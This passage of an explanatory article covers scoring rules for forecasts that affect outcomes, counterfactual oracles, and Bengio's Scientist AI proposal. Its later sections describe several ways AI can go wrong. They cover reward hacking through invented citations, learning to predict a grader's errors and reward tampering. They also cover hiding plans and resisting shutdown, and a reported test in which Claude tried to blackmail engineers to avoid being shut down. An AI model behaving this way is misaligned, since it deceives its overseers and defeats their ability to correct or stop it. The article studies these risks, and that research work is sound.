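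Repeated retraining can lead to the stable forecast. Suppose the model starts by announcing a shortage probability of 0. Shortages then occur 20% of the time, so retraining on the results raises the forecast to 0.2. That forecast raises the shortage rate to 30%, the next forecast of 0.3 raises it to 35%, and the forecasts approach 0.4.

Reinforcement learning leads to a different result if the developer publishes every sampled forecast and rewards it according to what happens next. Forecasts of 0 then earn more on average than forecasts of 0.4, so training makes them more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues compare several setups:

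| How the developer trains the model | Forecasts it tends to produce |
|---|---|
| Retraining on the outcomes that followed earlier forecasts | Self-consistent |
| Gradient steps on each forecast's score, with the outcome held fixed | Self-consistent |
| Reinforcement learning in which each forecast affects its own reward through the outcome | Best-scoring |
| Estimating the average score of each possible forecast and choosing the best | Best-scoring |
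| Choosing among training methods by the total score each one earns | Best-scoring |

Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on past events might still learn to choose between forecasts by their expected scores, and go on doing so after deployment, when it knows that its forecasts have effects. Economic competition could also favour models whose forecasts happen to make the world easier to predict.

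Stability does not guarantee a good outcome either. In the bank example with three self-consistent forecasts, retraining from a forecast of 50% ends at 10%, but retraining from 70% ends at 90%. An unlucky starting point can therefore lead to a bank run, even though retraining doesn't select the run for its score.

### Fining the forecaster

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that fines a forecaster for misreporting. In one of its models, the event's chance drifts part of the way from its original value towards the forecast. The petrol example is the case where the original value is 0.4 and the chance drifts halfway. Suppose the expected fine for a forecast p is (m/2)(p − 0.4)². The best report under the Brier score is then 0.4 − 0.1/m, which is 0.3 for m = 1 and 0.39 for m = 10. With any strictly proper rule, some error remains however large the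 fine, except in special cases such as an original chance of exactly one half. Replacing the score with a fixed payment while keeping the fine removes the error, because the forecaster can then gain only by avoiding the fine.

But an auditor who can calculate this fine already knows roughly what the forecast should be. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and finds it unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract the penalty from a training reward, so not knowing what the forecast should be seems the greater obstacle.

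An auditor who doesn't know how people react to forecasts can't predict the direction of the error. With drift, the best reports are too extreme. If extreme forecasts instead make the event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home, the best reports are too close to 50%.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a reward that doesn't depend on how the answer influences the outcome. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. With a small probability, say 1%, a computer hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper rule. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of 0. Only hidden answers are scored, so the oracle's best report is the event's probability if nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a counterfactual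 oracle.

Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage is 30% without a forecast. An oracle announces 30%, and the announcement raises the chance to 35%. More training can't remove this error, as Armstrong and O'Rourke showed by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict almost perfectly the profits companies would earn if nobody read the forecasts, so companies whose forecasts were read earned 30% more than it had predicted.

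This error can be an advantage in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will keep the predicted events from happening. A counterfactual oracle can forecast an epidemic even if people will stop it because of the warning.

The method has other costs:

- The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so at a rate of 1% a developer needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored ones.
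- The computer must be able to check the outcome without being open to manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.
- Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict what happens when people read the second answer.

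*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. This would avoid withholding real answers, but the forecasts would depend on how accurate that model is.

### A forecast for each possible response

Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each response people might make. In a Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents them. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one to many, so no single forecast can be accurate. A self-consistent forecast would always exist if the chance of many cases varied continuously with the forecast, but here the policy switches abruptly. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whichever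 policy follows. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response.

Scoring only the forecast for the response people choose can reward misreporting, a problem Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%, and a doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the model gives accurate forecasts, the doctor chooses A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the model instead forecasts 20% for A and 25% for B, the doctor chooses B and the expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody tries A, so the false forecast goes undetected. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule prevents misreporting for every way forecasts might affect the choice.

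One of their two remedies is to reward the model with the user's payoff plus a proper score too small to make a worse action attractive. In the treatment example, a cure has a payoff of 1 and the actions' expected payoffs differ by 0.25, so the added score must vary by less than 0.25. The developer has to write down the user's payoffs and know the smallest gap between actions.

The other remedy is to score only the forecast's error, not the event's unpredictability. This requires at least two outcomes for each response under the same forecast. The penalty is the debiased squared gap described earlier, which averages zero for an accurate forecast however unpredictable the event is. But like other measures of calibration alone, it does not reward informative forecasts.

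### Scoring several predictors against each other

Hudson has two or more predictors forecast the result of every action, and scores each one by its proper score minus the average of the others' proper scores. The resulting scores add up to zero. If one predictor steers the user towards a more predictable action, the others' proper scores also rise, and the gain cancels out.

Suppose two predictors know the true rates for treatments A and B, and the doctor uses the higher forecast for each treatment. If both claim that A works 20% of the time, the doctor chooses B and each predictor scores 0. If one of them instead truthfully says 50%, the doctor switches to A and the honest predictor beats the other by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the doctor chooses the better treatment and all predictors forecast its result honestly. Among rules that treat all outcomes, actions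 and predictors alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this. Forecasts for actions that the user doesn't take may still be wrong, because they are never checked against a result.

Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately trained the models through the effect of their forecasts on the user's choice. Without the zero-sum score, forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the user's gains levelled off. With the score, overall accuracy and the user's gains continued to rise. The method also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

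The proof assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves the case of predictors with different information to later work. The incentive to be honest also disappears if two copies of a model always give identical forecasts, because each scores 0 whether or not the forecasts are honest. In one version of the experiment, Hudson avoided this by holding one copy fixed while updating the other.

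Training methods that compare each forecast's score with its group's average, such as Turtel and colleagues', already resemble joint scoring. If a developer published one forecast from the group and scored all of them on the outcome, making the event more predictable would tend to improve every score, so the comparison with the average would cancel much of the gain. The gain would not cancel if each forecast went to a different audience and had its own outcome.

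## Whether proper scores are harder to exploit than accuracy or approval

A proper score stops a model from gaining by misstating its confidence. The model may still gain by changing the outcome, as in the bank example, or by influencing whoever marks the answer. Both are also possible when the reward is for accuracy or approval, and approval allows other ways to gain.

### One question under three rewards

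Suppose a user asks a question and says they think the answer is B. The model estimates that A has a 0.6 chance of being right and B has a 0.2 chance. If the reward is accuracy, answering A earns 0.6 on average and answering B earns 0.2, whatever confidence the model states. If the reward is the user's approval, and the user approves of agreement, answering B earns 1. Under RLCR's reward, which is correctness minus the Brier score, answering A earns 0.36 on average if the model states its honest confidence of 60%, and 0.20 if it claims 100%. Answering B with an honest confidence of 20% earns 0.04.

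| | Accuracy | Approval | Correctness minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Always give the likeliest answer | Give the answer the grader will like best | Give the likeliest answer, with the chance that the grader accepts it |
| Gain from overstating confidence | None, but no loss either | Positive if confidence impresses the grader | Negative |
| Gain from agreeing with a mistaken user | None | Positive | None |
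| Gain from an easier question (0.9 chance instead of 0.5) | 0.40 | Depends on the grader | 0.56 |
| Gain from influencing the outcome or the grader | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Proved | Guessing never scores worse than abstaining | A very capable model learns the grader's predictable errors | Honest confidence is best if the marking is fixed |
| Measured in small models | Calibration error of 0.37 | No significant effect on calibration | Calibration error of 0.03 |
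| Argued only | Powerful models would tamper with the reward | Powerful models would tamper with the reward | Training on fixed records would prevent this |

The agreement entries assume that the user grades the answer only in the approval column. The calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.03 come from the HotpotQA experiment described earlier.

### What approval does to calibration

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, makes a model's probabilities less reliable. The model, Qwen3-8B, earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. It earned up to 0.5 more for words that expressed certainty. After 750 training steps, Sahoo compared it with the original model and with a copy fine-tuned on 3,000 correct trivia answers,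 using 1,000 exam questions. Sahoo measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option.

| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The calibration error rose by 0.006 compared with the original model. If the training had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 38% of the time, or 41% in the comparison with the other fine-tuned copy. The experiment did not find the "collapse" in the paper's title, which Sahoo expects from stronger training.

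The experiment may have been too weak to detect an effect. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so it was already fairly resistant. One copy was then trained with reinforcement learning and the other with ordinary fine-tuning, so even a clear difference between them could not be attributed to sycophancy alone. The test also used ordinary exam questions, whereas a sycophantic model is most likely to be miscalibrated when the user has already stated an opinion.

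Sahoo also recalibrated all three models on 200 of the questions and tested them on the other 800. The error was then 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the model fine-tuned on correct answers, and 0.060 for the original model. Sahoo suggests that the gap between the first two is lasting damage from the reward, but the evidence for this is weak because the original model's error was higher than both.

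The comparisons of pretrained and instruction-tuned models described earlier found larger losses of calibration. But developers combine approval with other objectives in that stage of training, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of approval. The stronger argument against approval, given in the table, is that it rewards whatever the grader likes most, even when the model's own estimate favors another answer.

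### Predicting the grader

As with the judge of short answers described earlier, a proper score rewards a model for stating the chance that the grader will accept its answer, not the chance that the answer is true. Suppose the grader accepts every true answer but also accepts 20% of false ones, at random. If an answer has a chance p of being true, the chance that the grader accepts it is

p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p.

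The table shows the expected reward, using correctness minus the Brier score, for stating each of the two probabilities.

| Chance the answer is true | Chance the grader accepts it | Reward for stating the first | Reward for stating the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.574 | 0.578 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.350 | 0.360 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.040 |

Only half of the answers stated at 60% are true, but an auditor who uses the same grader will find the trained model perfectly calibrated because the grader accepts 60% of them. The auditor can correct this by having experts check a sample. A sample with 500 false answers is enough to estimate the grader's 20% error rate on false answers to within about 3.5 percentage points. The auditor can then recover the chance that an answer is true by subtracting 0.2 from its stated probability and dividing by 0.8.

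With random errors, the answer most likely to be true also still earns the most, because 0.2 + 0.8p rises with p. Predictable errors can change which answer earns the most. Suppose the grader accepts a false answer only if it cites a source, real or invented, and that 20% of the model's false answers do so before training. The grader's overall error rate is initially the same as with random errors. But any answer with an invented citation now earns the full reward of 1 at a stated confidence of 100%, while an honest answer with no citation and a 0.7 chance of being true earns 0.49. Training would therefore favor invented citations, and the reward would no longer depend on the answer itself. The rewards that Tan and colleagues prove safe from confidence reward hacking don't prevent this, because the proof assumes a well-defined set of correct answers and a check that recognizes them.

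*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two general results about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. The first applies when the grader makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict. A model that always acts optimally for its reward, even when conditions change, will then give the answers the grader would believe instead of its own best guesses.

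Their second theorem covers a grader that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In their example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model could learn to recognize working code or to predict what the engineer would say, and both would earn the same reward. The two resulting models would give different answers only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. According to the theorem, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable model over another may produce the one that predicts the grader.

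Friedl and colleagues consider models that name a single answer, but the second argument also applies to stated probabilities. Suppose one model states the chance that the code works and another states the chance that the engineer will approve it. On the training examples they would give the same numbers, so every scoring rule would score them equally. On the subtle bug, the first model might state 2% and the other 98%.

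The theorem does not estimate how likely the bad result is. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could also use feedback based on a model's internal workings, which the theorem does not cover. They add that a scoring rule encourages honesty by giving honest reports the best expected score, which works only if the forecaster wants the score. After deployment nobody scores the answers, so honesty depends on what the model learned in training.

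### Easier questions and control of the score

A model can also gain by answering an easier question than the one the user asked. Asked which treatment would work best for a patient, it might name the one that guidelines list first. If the grader accepts this, the model's chance of being right could rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Its expected reward would then rise by 0.40 under accuracy, but by 0.56 under RLCR, from 0.25 to 0.81, because RLCR's expected reward is the square of that chance when the model reports it honestly. The proper score therefore increases the incentive to switch questions, and the grader has to check that the answer addresses the original one.

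Besides influencing the outcome, as in the petrol and bank examples, a model with enough access could change the score directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors, makes this argument. A computer stores each reward as a number in its memory, and a model that understands its own training may realize that each past success put a high number there. If it could write the number itself, it could get the maximum reward without doing any of its tasks. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to hide its plans until they could no longer do so. The paper compares such a model to a bear that learned tricks for fish as a cub and later realizes that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

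They note that models have shown weak forms of such tampering in scenarios that researchers set up for the purpose, but the rest of the argument is theoretical. This argument applies equally to a reward based on a proper score, since a Brier score is also a number stored in memory.

### Bengio's case for a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio's proposed solution is to train a model only to estimate probabilities, in a way that never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design, which they call Scientist AI. It has three parts:

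- Before training, software labels each item of data as either a direct observation, such as a measurement or a proof, or a claim that somebody made. A press release announcing that a drug cures migraine becomes "the company stated that the drug cures migraine".
- The predictor learns from a fixed set of these records to give the probability of one statement given others. Whenever it has to explain why somebody made a claim, it must also estimate whether the claim is true.
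- Separate program code decides whether to release an answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set amount.

The labels are meant to stop the predictor from imitating the people whose writing it learns from. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the design.

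Under a rule called consequence invariance, nothing that happens because of a deployed answer may affect the training of the model that gave it. Developers may not choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors in deployment, though they may add later events to the records for a future model. Training on human approval breaks this rule because people's reactions to the answers are the reward. RLCR comes much closer to meeting the rule with a fixed answer key, but not with a language-model judge that the answer can sway.

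Fortune (2026) reports Bengio's view that systems trained to achieve outcomes can develop hidden goals, and mentions a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. This is evidence of a problem with current models, but it doesn't show that a Scientist AI would avoid it.

### Could the predictor steer its own scoring?

A predictor that can forecast how people will react to its answers could also forecast how they will score it. Critics therefore doubt that removing the reward for consequences removes the danger. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an effect is different from seeking it. The predictor could forecast that announcing a 95% chance of a bank run would cause one, but training would never have rewarded it for choosing that forecast. When several forecasts would each be accurate once announced, the program code chooses among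 them using rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, a rule could select a 10% forecast over a 90% one.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and their main theorem bounds the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favored some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, but they only argue that R and C are small.

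Their argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger in 40 separate questions. If each underestimate had an independent chance of one half, the chance of all 40 would be about one in a trillion. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. If it had learned to overlook one kind of harm, it might get all 40 questions wrong at once. The size of R therefore depends on how often such shared errors occur, which experiments would have to measure.

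Learning to predict people's beliefs instead of the truth would be a shared error of this kind. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues answer that the predictor has separate ways to express "somebody claimed this" and "this is true", so a user can ask for the second. They expect "this is true" to keep its intended meaning because it must fit measurements, translations, contradictions and many people's claims together. They say experiments must check this premise, for instance by asking about the same claim in both forms. They also accept that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and say the problem is only partly solved. A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* claims only that such a system will not lie, though it may withhold what it knows.

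### Honest predictions that still cause harm

An earlier paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), also favored prediction, arguing that its simplicity probably makes it the easiest objective to instil in a model. But it warned that a predictor might, without its users knowing, predict the output of another AI system with harmful goals. Labelling each text with its source should help, provided the label names the right author.

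The post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. The predictor would have no goals, but anyone who followed the plan would create a system with goals. In Bengio's design, the check on predicted harm should catch such an answer if the predictor detects the danger, but Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data would let it do so. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems of agents built on the predictor.

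That last exclusion matters because many developers want agents. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, though the theorem does not establish this. Wiblin adds that critics doubt the method would be as sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

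*AI Safety* (2026) recommends the predictor as one of several safeguards. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty. Fixed criteria would then determine whether to install it, ask a person or stop. The paper adds controls that are partly independent of the predictor, which would help if the predictor had learned its graders' mistakes.
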